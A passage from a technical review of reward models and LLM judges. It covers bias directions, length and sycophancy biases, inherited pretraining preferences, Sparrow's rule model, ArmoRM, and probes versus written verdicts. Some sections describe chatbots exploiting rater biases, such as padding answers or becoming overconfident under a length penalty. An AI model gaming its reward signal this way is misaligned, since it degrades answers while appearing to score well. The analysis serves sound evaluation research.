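| Doubts about citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 54% |
| Other reviewers' opinions | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 | 51% |
| Remarks about revision | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 45% |

The team measured the last column on altered answers that it had not used to find the directions. Asking a language model to rewrite the answer without the cue reduced the bias by only 9% to 15%.

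The comparison with random directions shows that the effect isn't just damage from a large disturbance. But it is a weak control by itself. The team fitted each direction to cases where the cue had moved the score substantially, so a direction that simply lowers scores would also pass. Steering with another cue's direction is a better test. It produced about 40% to 45% of the full effect, so much of what steering changes is probably common to several biases, and the rest is specific to one.

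Xu and colleagues also used the hidden states to predict when a cue would lower the smaller Llama's score. On three benchmarks left out of training, the AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model given only the text. But the text model wasn't trained on this judge's behaviour, so we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from the hidden states. A text classifier trained on the same examples would be a fairer comparison.

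### From influence to use

Steering the hidden states both ways along a direction shows that the direction is sufficient to move the score, but not that the model normally relies on it. Xu and colleagues do not claim that it does.

We can test this by copying part of a hidden state from one run to another. For example, two answers about warfarin might differ only in "can" and "can't", so that one is safe and the other dangerous. We run the rater on the dangerous answer, but replace the hidden state's component along the learned direction with the one from the safe answer. If the rating rises to that of the safe answer, this component accounts for the word's effect on the rating. Doing the same with a fluent and a clumsy version of the safe answer should not change the rating. If it does, the direction reflects style as well as danger.

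A large effect can still be hard to explain. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a 7-billion-parameter model would solve a problem. Then, one layer at a time, they set to zero the 1% of hidden-state coordinates that mattered most to the probe. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, while zeroing random coordinates left it at 74.6%. In one of these layers, a test of factual recall showed little change.

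The model's mathematical performance clearly depends on those coordinates, but the reason may not be that they estimate its chance of success, as the name "reward subsystem" suggests. The researchers call their causal evidence preliminary and point out that the selected coordinates may overlap with ones that have unusually large values. Disrupting those could harm reasoning for other reasons.

### Which features drive fine-tuned reward models?

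In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) combined paired edits with interventions on five fine-tuned reward models. To find a length direction, they subtracted the average final hidden state of concise correct answers from that of wordy correct answers to the same questions. They then removed this direction from the hidden state before the reward head.

Removing the direction reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 in an older model built on DeBERTa, tested on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. Length had therefore influenced that model's scores. Average accuracy on the benchmark across the five reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%, so the models could choose the better answer nearly as well without the direction.

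Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to discourage wordiness, had the opposite fault and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A rater with this bias could mark down the clumsy warning about warfarin for telling the patient to ask a pharmacist.

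Removing a direction also reduced the bias against doubt, but it did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the agreement direction made them less likely to agree with users even when the users were right. A user's agreement with an answer is sometimes evidence that it is correct, and a single direction can't separate those cases from the ones where the user is wrong.

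Fein and colleagues chose in advance which biases to look for, but sparse autoencoders can suggest others. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds an autoencoder into a reward model so that developers can trace each score to a small number of features. *SAFER* (2025) searches a reward model for safety-related features, then tests them by corrupting and cleaning the preference data. A feature's name is still an interpretation of the texts that activate it, so a feature named "sound reasoning" could actually detect boxed answers.

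### Preferences inherited from pre-training

A rater can also give higher scores to something that its labels never rewarded. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", relatively higher, while those built on Google's Gemma did so for words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". The difference was moderate (Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43), and the base models' token probabilities differed in the same way.

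To rule out differences in training data, the team trained reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma on the same preference pairs with the same settings. The gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed during training. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap stabilised without closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

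The gap was also large in two of Yang, Ding and colleagues' Generalizable Reward Models, which were trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Keeping the text loss may have preserved the base models' preferences along with the useful features. Christian and colleagues say that testing this requires a more targeted experiment, since they had no matching models trained without the text loss.

Raters usually score answers much longer than one word, so the effect on full answers is uncertain. But the mechanism is plausible for any criterion. For example, training on labels for "gives no dangerous advice" raises the scores of safe answers and lowers those of dangerous ones. If words about freedom and love are equally common in both, its effects on the scores of those words roughly cancel out, so it does little to remove a preference for them that the rater had at the start.

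A surface classifier trained on the labels would miss such a preference, because it isn't in the labels. Training raters from two different base models on the same labels could reveal it. If the raters disagree about equally safe answers, something other than the criterion is affecting at least one of them. Agreement doesn't rule this out, because both may have learned the same shortcut.

### When is a correlate good enough?

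Developers can fairly reply that they only need a good ranking, whatever the rater tracks to produce it. In the earlier example, the length rater is more accurate than the criterion rater whenever the longer answer is better in more than 80% of pairs. If this stays true of ordinary outputs, and occasional bad choices do little harm, replacing the length rater with the criterion rater would make the product worse.

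This defence depends on the correlation holding, and training a chatbot to score well with the rater can break it, because the chatbot can add words without adding quality. Removing length from the score may then shift the problem to another trait. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight Llama with a reward model and a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

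Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed test set can't show whether a change to the reward removes a bias or shifts it to another feature, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set. The answers that would reveal the difference may appear only after the chatbot has trained on the altered reward. The researchers recommend measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in outputs selected using the altered reward or produced by a chatbot trained on it, and repeating this with at least two starting chatbots.

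## How are reward models related to criterion-trained raters?

A reward model has the same parts as a fine-tuned rater: a pre-trained language model, a head that outputs a score, and weights adjusted to fit labels. It differs in its labels, which usually record which of two answers someone preferred rather than whether a single answer meets a criterion.

Later reward models followed the pattern of the one built for InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models from 2022 that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues built it from a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights, partly because training was sometimes unstable with 175 billion. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the model overfitted in a single pass over the data, so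 they trained on all the pairs from each prompt at once.

The finished model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers it had learned from, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. The training labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of choices, so the model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would have.

### What a score of zero means

As noted earlier, the pairwise loss doesn't fix a zero point, so the same score can mean different things for different prompts. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

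| Question | Safe answer | Dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen with warfarin | 3 | 1 |
| Eating undercooked chicken | −1 | −3 |

The model orders both pairs correctly, so its accuracy on a benchmark made of such pairs would be 100%. But the dangerous answer about warfarin scores higher than the safe answer about chicken, so no single cut-off separates safe answers from dangerous ones. The AUROC across all four answers is only 0.75.

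A developer who wants a threshold can collect answers with yes/no safety labels and fit

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma(a\,r + c)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $a$ and $c$ are constants. This makes the scores meaningful on average. It can't repair the example above, because $a$ and $c$ are the same for every prompt and the error differs between prompts.

Another option is to add some absolute information during training. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) did this for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They asked people to say when every answer in a comparison was poor, and trained the reward model to give those answers negative scores. A score of zero then corresponds loosely to a standard of quality, though not to any one criterion.

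### Criteria mixed in unknown proportions

A preference also combines several criteria without recording how much each one counted. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for help and 0.4 for safety, while answer B scores 0.6 and 0.8. The better answer depends on the weights:

| Weight on help | Weight on safety | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

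The two answers tie when the weight on help is 4/7, or about 0.57. If a labeller chooses A, we learn only that they gave help more weight than that, assuming they judge by a weighted sum.

Suppose half the labellers use the first set of weights and half use the second. Their preferences then split evenly between A and B, so a reward model that minimises the pairwise loss would give both answers the same score, although no labeller thinks they are equally good.

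In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A labeller who followed both sets of instructions could prefer one of two outputs in training and the other in the evaluation. The reward model learned only from the training labels.

Developers who have separate labels for each criterion still need to weight the criteria if they want a single score. But they can see those weights and change them without collecting new labels.

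### Sparrow's rule model

Glaese and colleagues fine-tuned two raters for their chatbot, Sparrow, from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The preference model learned from people's choices between answers. The rule model takes a conversation and one of 23 rules, such as a ban on financial advice, and predicts "Yes" or "No" for whether the chatbot broke the rule. Most of the rule model's labels came from people who tried to make the chatbot break a particular rule and then recorded whether it had.

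The two raters share Chinchilla's bottom 64 layers, which the team froze, and each has its own version of the top 16. The hidden states at layer 64 therefore had to contain the information needed for both kinds of rating.

When Glaese and colleagues trained a chatbot on the preference score alone, people preferred its answers much more often, but it broke more rules. Adding the rule score reduced the violations. They point out that many of the people who chose between answers had never done the rule task, so they may have picked rule-breaking answers without realising it. Even with both scores, Sparrow showed no improvement on a few rules, including the one against medical advice. The team had collected less data for those rules, and Sparrow often found web pages that seemed to support its medical answers.

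Specific rules also produced more consistent labels. On the same conversations, agreement between people was 0.53 when they judged specific harm rules and the team combined the results into "was any rule broken?". It was 0.37 when they judged a single general rule against harm. (The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.)

In a small experiment, the team trained a rule model and a general safety classifier on the same conversations. The rule model detected whether any rule had been broken with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the general classifier. With half the training data, the AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.69. The labels may not explain the whole gap, because the rule model predicted an existing word while the general classifier used a new linear head. The test set also had only about 160 conversations.

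To choose among several candidate answers, Sparrow combined its raters as follows:

$$R = \sigma(r - \bar{r})\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $r$ is the preference score, $\bar{r}$ is the average preference score on validation data, and $p_i$ is the probability that the answer obeys rule $i$. An answer that certainly breaks a rule gets zero, whatever its preference score. The formula is surprisingly lenient when a violation is likely but not certain. If all 23 rules enter it, an answer with a 90% chance of breaking one rule and no chance of breaking the others loses only about 10% of its score, since $0.1^{1/23} \approx 0.90$. If that answer's preference score is 1 above average, it gets 0.66 and beats an average answer that obeys every rule, which gets 0.50. A separate threshold for each rule would have removed the first answer.

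### ArmoRM's nineteen attributes

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model that scores 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They froze an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model that had already been trained on preference pairs, then fitted a linear head for each attribute using graded labels from eight datasets. The heads are therefore probes on a frozen, preference-trained model, and the team could fit them on an ordinary CPU.

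To combine the 19 scores, they trained a small network called a gate. It takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i\,(r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}})$$

where $g_i$ is the gate's weight for attribute $i$ and $r_i$ is the attribute's score. Most attribute scores rose with verbosity, so the team chose each $\lambda_i$ to cancel that correlation on a reference dataset.

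The weights can change from prompt to prompt. For a recipe, the gate might give helpfulness a weight of 0.7, so answer A in the earlier example would win. For a question about drugs, it might give safety a weight of 0.7, and B would win by 0.74 to 0.55. The gate learns the weights from preference pairs, so nobody sets them in advance, but a developer can inspect them.

RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. These were the results in 2024:

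| Category | Original preference-trained model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| Hard chat | 65.1% | 76.8% |
| Safety | 87.8% | 92.2% |
| Reasoning | 86.4% | 97.3% |
| Overall | 83.6% | 89.0% |

(The overall score also includes some older test sets, at half weight.)

Since the network was frozen, both models computed the same hidden states. The original model's single head had therefore left useful information unread.

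However, the result is hard to interpret as a comparison of graded labels with pairwise ones, because ArmoRM's gate learned from ten sets of pairs and the correction for verbosity may also have helped. Wang, Xiong and colleagues do not report results without the gate or the correction.

One reason to expect ratings to work better than pairs is that pairs don't record how far apart two ratings were. Some popular preference datasets began as ratings from 1 to 5, which the developers converted into pairs. After the conversion, a pair rated 5 and 1 has the same label as a pair rated 3 and 2. One could test whether this matters by training two copies of a model, one on the ratings and one on the pairs made from them, but such controlled comparisons seem to be scarce.

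*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses ArmoRM to create training preferences from mixtures of two attributes in known proportions. This let the researchers test chatbots on attributes that were not used to train them.

*reward-lens* (2026) presents a software library that tracks how the gap between two answers' scores develops from layer to layer. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which has a single head, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way up the network, whichever attribute distinguished the answers. In ArmoRM, the gap reached half its final size earlier on average, but the depth varied much more between pairs. The paper interprets the difference as a sign of ArmoRM's multi-attribute design. But that design can't have changed what ArmoRM's layers compute, because they were frozen before the attribute heads were added.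 The difference must come from how the heads and gate use the layers' output, or from differences in the two models' pairwise training.

### What do a reward model's hidden states contain?

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models trained on preferences can also predict separate criteria. They froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its final hidden state at the last token of the answer. The labels covered six attributes: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The easy version of their benchmark, MRMBench, has two labels per attribute, such as "harmful" and "harmless", and the hard version adds a middle label. Each attribute had roughly 10,000 to 15,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples.

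The table compares Skywork with a Llama model of the same size that was not trained as a reward model. It also includes RM-Gemma-2B, a smaller reward model.

| Attribute (easy version) | RM-Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5% | 80.4% | 89.0% |
| Helpfulness | 71.7% | 66.3% | 70.8% |
| Correctness | 74.5% | 69.4% | 72.7% |
| Coherence | 72.5% | 67.0% | 70.1% |
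| Complexity | 90.9% | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 79.1% | 81.9% |
| Average | 74.4% | 75.2% | 79.2% |

Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences effectively, because they score higher than models without reward training. But an unrelated reward model, based on a different 3-billion-weight model, got almost the same six scores as RM-Gemma-2B, probably because both classifiers always chose the most common label. If so, that strategy scores 74.4% on average, and Skywork beat it only on harmlessness.

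The evidence is strong for harmlessness, where Skywork scored about 34 points above the apparent chance level and 9 points above the ordinary Llama model. Preference training therefore seems to have made harm easier to read from the hidden state, even though none of the labels rated harm separately.

The easy version is little evidence for or against reward models representing the other attributes. The researchers balanced the labels more evenly in training than they apparently are in the tests, so a classifier could have learned something real and still scored below one that only guessed. Measuring AUROC would have avoided this problem. In the hard version, the best model reached 70.1% on verbosity, while the models that were apparently guessing got about 62%, so at least some reward models represent more than harm.

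Some of the classifiers were also badly trained. One Mistral-based reward model scored 67.3% on harmlessness in the easy version and 79.3% in the hard one. Merging the hard version's two harmful labels would turn its classifier into one that scores at least 79.3% on the easy version, so the hidden states can't be the reason for the lower score. A low score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a reward model lacks the information.

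Huo and colleagues tried four layers in each of two reward models and found that the last layer worked best. In the frozen vision-language models discussed earlier, which were not trained to give ratings, the last layer was never the best. A likely reason for the difference is that reward training puts the head on the last layer, so the loss pushes useful information there.

### Do these scores predict a useful reward model?

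A reward model is useful if training a chatbot on its scores produces better answers. To test whether MRMBench predicts this, Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models, using two Llama models and between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs. They used each reward model to train a copy of the same chatbot. A language model then judged, for each attribute separately, whether the copy's answers were better than the original chatbot's.

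For every attribute, the correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the chatbot's win rate was above 0.8. The team also compared benchmarks on overall quality:

| Benchmark | Correlation with the trained chatbot's win rate |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.34 |
| RM-Bench | 0.78 |
| MRMBench | 0.89 |
| MRMBench and RM-Bench averaged | 0.92 |

These figures are imprecise because they come from only ten reward models. The usual approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.59 to 0.97 for MRMBench and −0.37 to 0.80 for RewardBench, which overlap.

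The ten models differed mainly in size and amount of training data. More data would probably improve both the classifiers and the chatbots, even if the attributes had no special importance. The evidence would be more convincing if the harmlessness classifier predicted the chatbot's harmlessness better than the verbosity classifier did, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

The experiment is still a reason not to choose a reward model from a pairwise leaderboard alone. Current standings are also hard to establish. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) uses Skywork-Reward-V2, citing its superior performance on several benchmarks but giving no scores.

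### Using more than the score

If a reward model's hidden states contain information that is missing from its score, developers can use both. Huo and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering method, to find typical hidden states for each attribute. While training a chatbot, they discarded any answer whose hidden state was far from all of these. The chatbot's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of answers at random.

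They interpret a short distance as a sign that the score relies on that attribute. But a short distance shows only that an answer resembles the labelled examples, and the reward head may not use whatever makes them similar. A simpler explanation for the gain is that the method removes unfamiliar answers, on which the reward model is less reliable.

Li, Fu and Guo used the hidden states to correct the scores themselves. Their method applies to training in which a chatbot writes several answers to each prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. They replace the rewards $r_i$ with values $x_i$ that minimise

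$$\sum_i (x_i - r_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i<j} K_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2$$

The first term keeps each value close to the original reward. The second pulls together the values of answers with similar hidden states. $K_{ij}$ is near 1 when two hidden states are close and near 0 when they are far apart. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull.

If we consider only two answers in the group, with rewards of 5 and 2, the method keeps their average and divides the gap between them by $1 + 2\lambda K$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $K = 0.9$, the rewards become about 4.04 and 2.96. With $K = 0.1$, they become 4.75 and 2.25.

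For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chatbot, this raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 51.5% to 57.8%. The average score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, barely changed (7.84 to 7.85). A Llama chatbot improved less.

Several comparisons suggest that the reward model's hidden states were responsible for the gain. Neither pulling all the rewards in a group towards their average nor measuring similarity by the rewards alone had much effect. Using the chatbot's own hidden states helped somewhat. Matching each answer with the reward model's hidden states for a different answer made the results worse than ordinary training. The experiments don't identify which criteria the extra information concerns.

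The method also assumes that answers with similar hidden states deserve similar rewards. This is reasonable when the answers are paraphrases that the reward model has scored differently. But "you can take ibuprofen with warfarin" and "you can't take ibuprofen with warfarin" may also have similar hidden states, and if they do, the method would raise the dangerous answer's score and lower the safe one's.

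## Do hidden-state raters do better than judges that write their verdict?

A generative judge that writes "yes" or "no" straight away in effect uses a linear head. That head's direction comes from the model's existing token vectors, whereas a trained head learns its direction from criterion labels.

A trained head should therefore have an advantage on any criterion with plenty of labels. A judge needs no labels, and it can explain its verdict or work through a hard case before reaching one.

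### Changing the criterion in the prompt

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested judges built on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The judges chose the better answer in each pair from RewardBench and saw every pair in both orders. In some runs the prompt included a rubric. For example, the safety rubrics defined a correct refusal and penalised refusing harmless requests.

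The rubric raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on safety pairs from 84.2% to 95.3%, with no training and about 26% more computation. It raised the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 71.6% to 84.5%. The smallest judge's accuracy fell from 47.8% to 44.0%, so a model apparently needs a certain level of ability before it can apply a written rule. The team wrote separate rubrics for each part of the benchmark, so the gains may be larger than a developer would get from a rubric written without the test in mind.

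A developer who wanted to change a trained head's criteria would have to label answers again. If a hospital decides that a safe answer about warfarin must also name an alternative painkiller, the developer can add one sentence to the judge's prompt but would need a new set of labels to update the head. Weng and colleagues found, however, that small changes in a policy's wording can also change many of a judge's verdicts.

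### Reasoning before the verdict

A head scores an answer after a fixed number of blocks. A judge that writes out its reasoning before its verdict feeds each token back into the model, so each new token gets another pass through all the blocks and can build on earlier conclusions. For the fluent answer on warfarin, such a judge could first write that both drugs raise the risk of bleeding, and then compare this with the answer's advice.

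Jayarao and colleagues compared the same Qwen3 models with and without this reasoning. The table shows the 4-billion judge.

| RewardBench category | Plain judge | With a rubric | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 78.5% | 96.1% |
| Average computation (plain judge = 1) | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

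Reasoning helped most where the judge had something to check, such as a proof or a program. On safety, reasoning helped less than the rubric did, probably because the hard part is knowing what counts as safe under the policy. The main comparison did not include a judge that used both reasoning and the rubric.

Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter judge more consistent. Its choice stayed the same 91.3% of the time when the order of the two answers was swapped, compared with 83.4% without reasoning. The computation figures understate the delay, because a model can process a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to write its own tokens one at a time.

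Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. The extra reasoning tokens helped most in mathematics and coding. On safety and factual knowledge, reasoning helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In the failures they examined, reasoning had led the judge to consider irrelevant factors.

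They therefore trained a router that decides, for each pair, whether the judge should reason. It maximises accuracy while keeping the average cost below a budget. To prepare for data unlike the training data, it gives case $i$ a weight proportional to

$$e^{(\bar{r} - r_i)/\tau}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, $\bar{r}$ is the average, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the effect. With $\tau = 1$, a wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a right one. If 20% of the verdicts are wrong, they make up about 40% of the total weight, so the router trains as though the data were harder than it is. The router applies a similar weighting to costs, so that an unusually expensive batch is less likely to exceed the budget.

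Both studies measured the effect of adding reasoning to a judge, but neither included a rater with a scalar head. They therefore don't show whether a reasoning judge would beat a fine-tuned rater built from the same model, or how much more compute the judge would use.

### Verdicts with reasons

Developers can also fine-tune a judge to explain its verdicts. An early example is *SAFETY-J* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 19,030 pairs of requests and answers in English and Chinese. Human experts checked or supplied the safety labels. Larger language models were then given the correct labels and wrote a critique of each answer.

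The trained judge averaged 84.1% accuracy over five test sets, compared with 71.8% for the same model before training and 77.6% for a prompted GPT-4o. Most of the lead over GPT-4o came from two of the five sets, one of which the team had built. Even so, a small judge trained on the right labels could beat a much larger prompted one, at least with the models of 2024.

Liu and colleagues trained the model to write its verdict before its critique, because writing the critique first had lowered accuracy in early experiments. The critique therefore can't have influenced the verdict. The critiques in the training data had also been written to justify a label already given. A moderator can use a critique to check the verdict, for example by looking up the drug interaction it mentions, but it is not a record of how the model reached that verdict.

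### Fifty judges and their own hidden states

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) compared judges' verdicts with probes trained on the same judges' hidden states. They wanted to find out whether a judge that gives a wrong verdict lacks the necessary information or has it but fails to use it in the verdict. The study covers 64 open models with 0.36 to 405 billion weights, 50 of which served as judges in the main experiments.

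The hardest test was the adversarial part of LLMBar, which contains pairs where the answer that looks better is worse. The researchers showed each judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results, which cancels any preference for the first or second position. The verdicts agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. On easier pairs from LLMBar, the median judge reached 89%.

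They then froze the judges, trained two kinds of probe on human labels from the same adversarial set, and scored the probes by cross-validation. The simpler one, a lens probe, estimates the verdict at every layer by applying the judge's own output layer to the hidden state there, and learns how much weight to give each estimate. For a judge with 40 layers, it has 41 trainable numbers. The other probe takes the hidden states themselves as input, compressed to 48 numbers.

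| Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, both orders averaged | 45.6% |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| Lens probe | 75.8% |
| Hidden-state probe | 84.6% |
| Lens probe, surface features removed | 61.0% |
| Hidden-state probe, surface features removed | 68.6% |

As the second row shows, a probe could do well on this set by favouring short answers. The researchers therefore removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and retrained the probes. The hidden-state probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. On a subset balanced for length, a probe scored 68.4% and the written verdicts scored 48.2%.

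These judges' hidden states therefore contained information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect. That information could still come from subtler correlates than the nine that were removed, but answer length can't explain it.

The gap between 45.6% and 84.6% is much weaker evidence for replacing judges with probes. The probe had labels from the test's own source, so it could learn that attractive answers tend to lose there, while the judge had only a prompt. The judge's verdicts also came from the probabilities of the verdict tokens, apparently without any reasoning first. In experiments by Jayarao and colleagues, reasoning alone raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 60.1% to 78.8% on hard chat pairs, many of which set correctness against style.

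The probes also depended on the benchmark they were trained for. When Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe on seven benchmarks and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each benchmark, it beat the judge's verdict on only one of the eight. A different way of pooling the data did transfer, but the gain was about 3 points. So a developer would need labels from each new kind of data to use a probe, but could use the same judge on all of them.

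### Where the gain disappears

The researchers repeated the comparison on eight benchmarks. For each, they also trained a classifier that saw only the lengths of the answers.

| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict, both orders | Lens probe | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 81.5% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
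| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 62.2% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 56.3% | 55.5% |

The probes helped most where length predicted the label. The rank correlation between the length classifier's accuracy and the lens probe's gain over a single-order verdict was 0.90, and it was 0.95 when the researchers used length scores from one run to predict the gains in a second. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, where length predicted the label no better than chance, averaging the verdicts from the two orders did as well as a lens probe or slightly better.

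Some of this correlation is expected because, when length predicts the label, a probe can gain by picking up length from the hidden states. On RewardBench 2, length alone beat both probes, and after the surface features were removed, the hidden states predicted the labels only 8.6 points better than would be expected with random labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest training a probe only if the length classifier scores above about 75%, though they describe this as a rule of thumb from eight benchmarks.

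Across six judges and four benchmarks, the lens probe, trained on 256 labels, averaged 68.2% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for judges told to ignore length and position and 58.1% for a majority vote over five sampled verdicts. The probe was ahead only on RewardBench 2 and LLMBar, and was 1 to 5 points behind on the other two benchmarks. Neither the fixed prompt nor the majority vote could use the 256 labels, so a prompt containing some of them as examples would have been a fairer comparison.

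The researchers also altered hidden states in 41 of the judges as they ran. Copying in the hidden state from a run with the answers swapped began to change the verdict about 58% of the way up the network, but the model's own output layer could not decode the verdict until about 91%. Removing a direction that recorded length eliminated the judges' preference for long answers but did not improve their agreement with people.

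Scalar heads may lose information in the same way. In the reward models the researchers tested, scores read from a middle layer had a rank correlation with human labels about 0.2 to 0.3 higher than scores from the reward head. Picking the best layer after seeing the results exaggerates such a gap, but the gap still suggests that the problem is not limited to models that write their verdicts.

### Training the judge on the same labels

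A developer with labels could also use them to train the judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram ran two comparisons of this kind, with different models, benchmarks and numbers of labels, so only figures in the same column of the table are comparable.

| Method | One 24-billion judge, 3,349 labels | Four judges, 256 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no training | 70.0% | 55.0% |
| Lens probe on the frozen judge | 75.3% | 63.4% |
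| Full fine-tuning | 65.9% | not tested |
| LoRA | not tested | 72.4% |

In the first comparison, full fine-tuning lowered the judge's overall accuracy, mostly because its accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety preferences, fell from 71.6% to 56.9%. Its accuracy on the other benchmarks combined rose from 69.0% to 71.5%, still below the probe's 78.1%.

The gap of 9.4 points on 590 test pairs is about three and a half times its standard error, so the choice of pairs is unlikely to explain it. The training recipe might, because the team ran the training only once, with default settings, and didn't search for a better learning rate. The fine-tuned judge learned to write verdicts in the required format, which it had almost never done before, but learned little else. In experiments by Alderete and colleagues, changing the learning rate was enough to remove a gap between two training methods,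 and the same could be true here. Mukherjee and Sitaram say that their result doesn't show that probes beat well-tuned fine-tuning.

The LoRA results make it more plausible that full fine-tuning did poorly on safety because of a bad training recipe. With only 256 labels, LoRA raised accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF from 66.7% to 75.3%, while the probe lowered it to 59.2%. On LLMBar, LoRA reached 88.1% and the probe 77.4%. Neither helped on JudgeBench. Since LoRA improved safety judgments with a few hundred labels, it would be strange for full fine-tuning on thousands to worsen them unless something had gone wrong in training.

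The LoRA comparison doesn't settle the question in favour of training either. Both comparisons used the lens probe, which was weaker than the hidden-state probe on seven of the eight benchmarks, so a hidden-state probe might have narrowed the 9-point gap. The trained model in both was also a judge that writes its verdict, so neither comparison tested a fine-tuned rater with its own head.

A fairer experiment would use the same model and labels for every method, and put equal effort into choosing each method's settings. It would compare the hidden-state probe with LoRA and full fine-tuning, each tested with a written verdict and with a new head, and with a judge that has not been fine-tuned but reasons before giving its verdict. It would also need a test set from another source, because the probes did worst when the benchmark changed.

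### Scoring one answer at a time

Most quality and safety raters see one answer, not a pair. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had a large model, DeepSeek-V3, score answers to mathematics and science questions on five aspects, such as logicality and fluency, each from 1 to 5. They then tried to predict these scores with small models, using prompts, fine-tuning or probes on frozen hidden states.

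The table gives F1 out of 100, averaged over the five aspects and three sets of questions. For the simpler task, a score of 4 or 5 counts as high quality.

| Model | Method | High or low quality | Score from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | Prompted | 51.7 | 18.0 |
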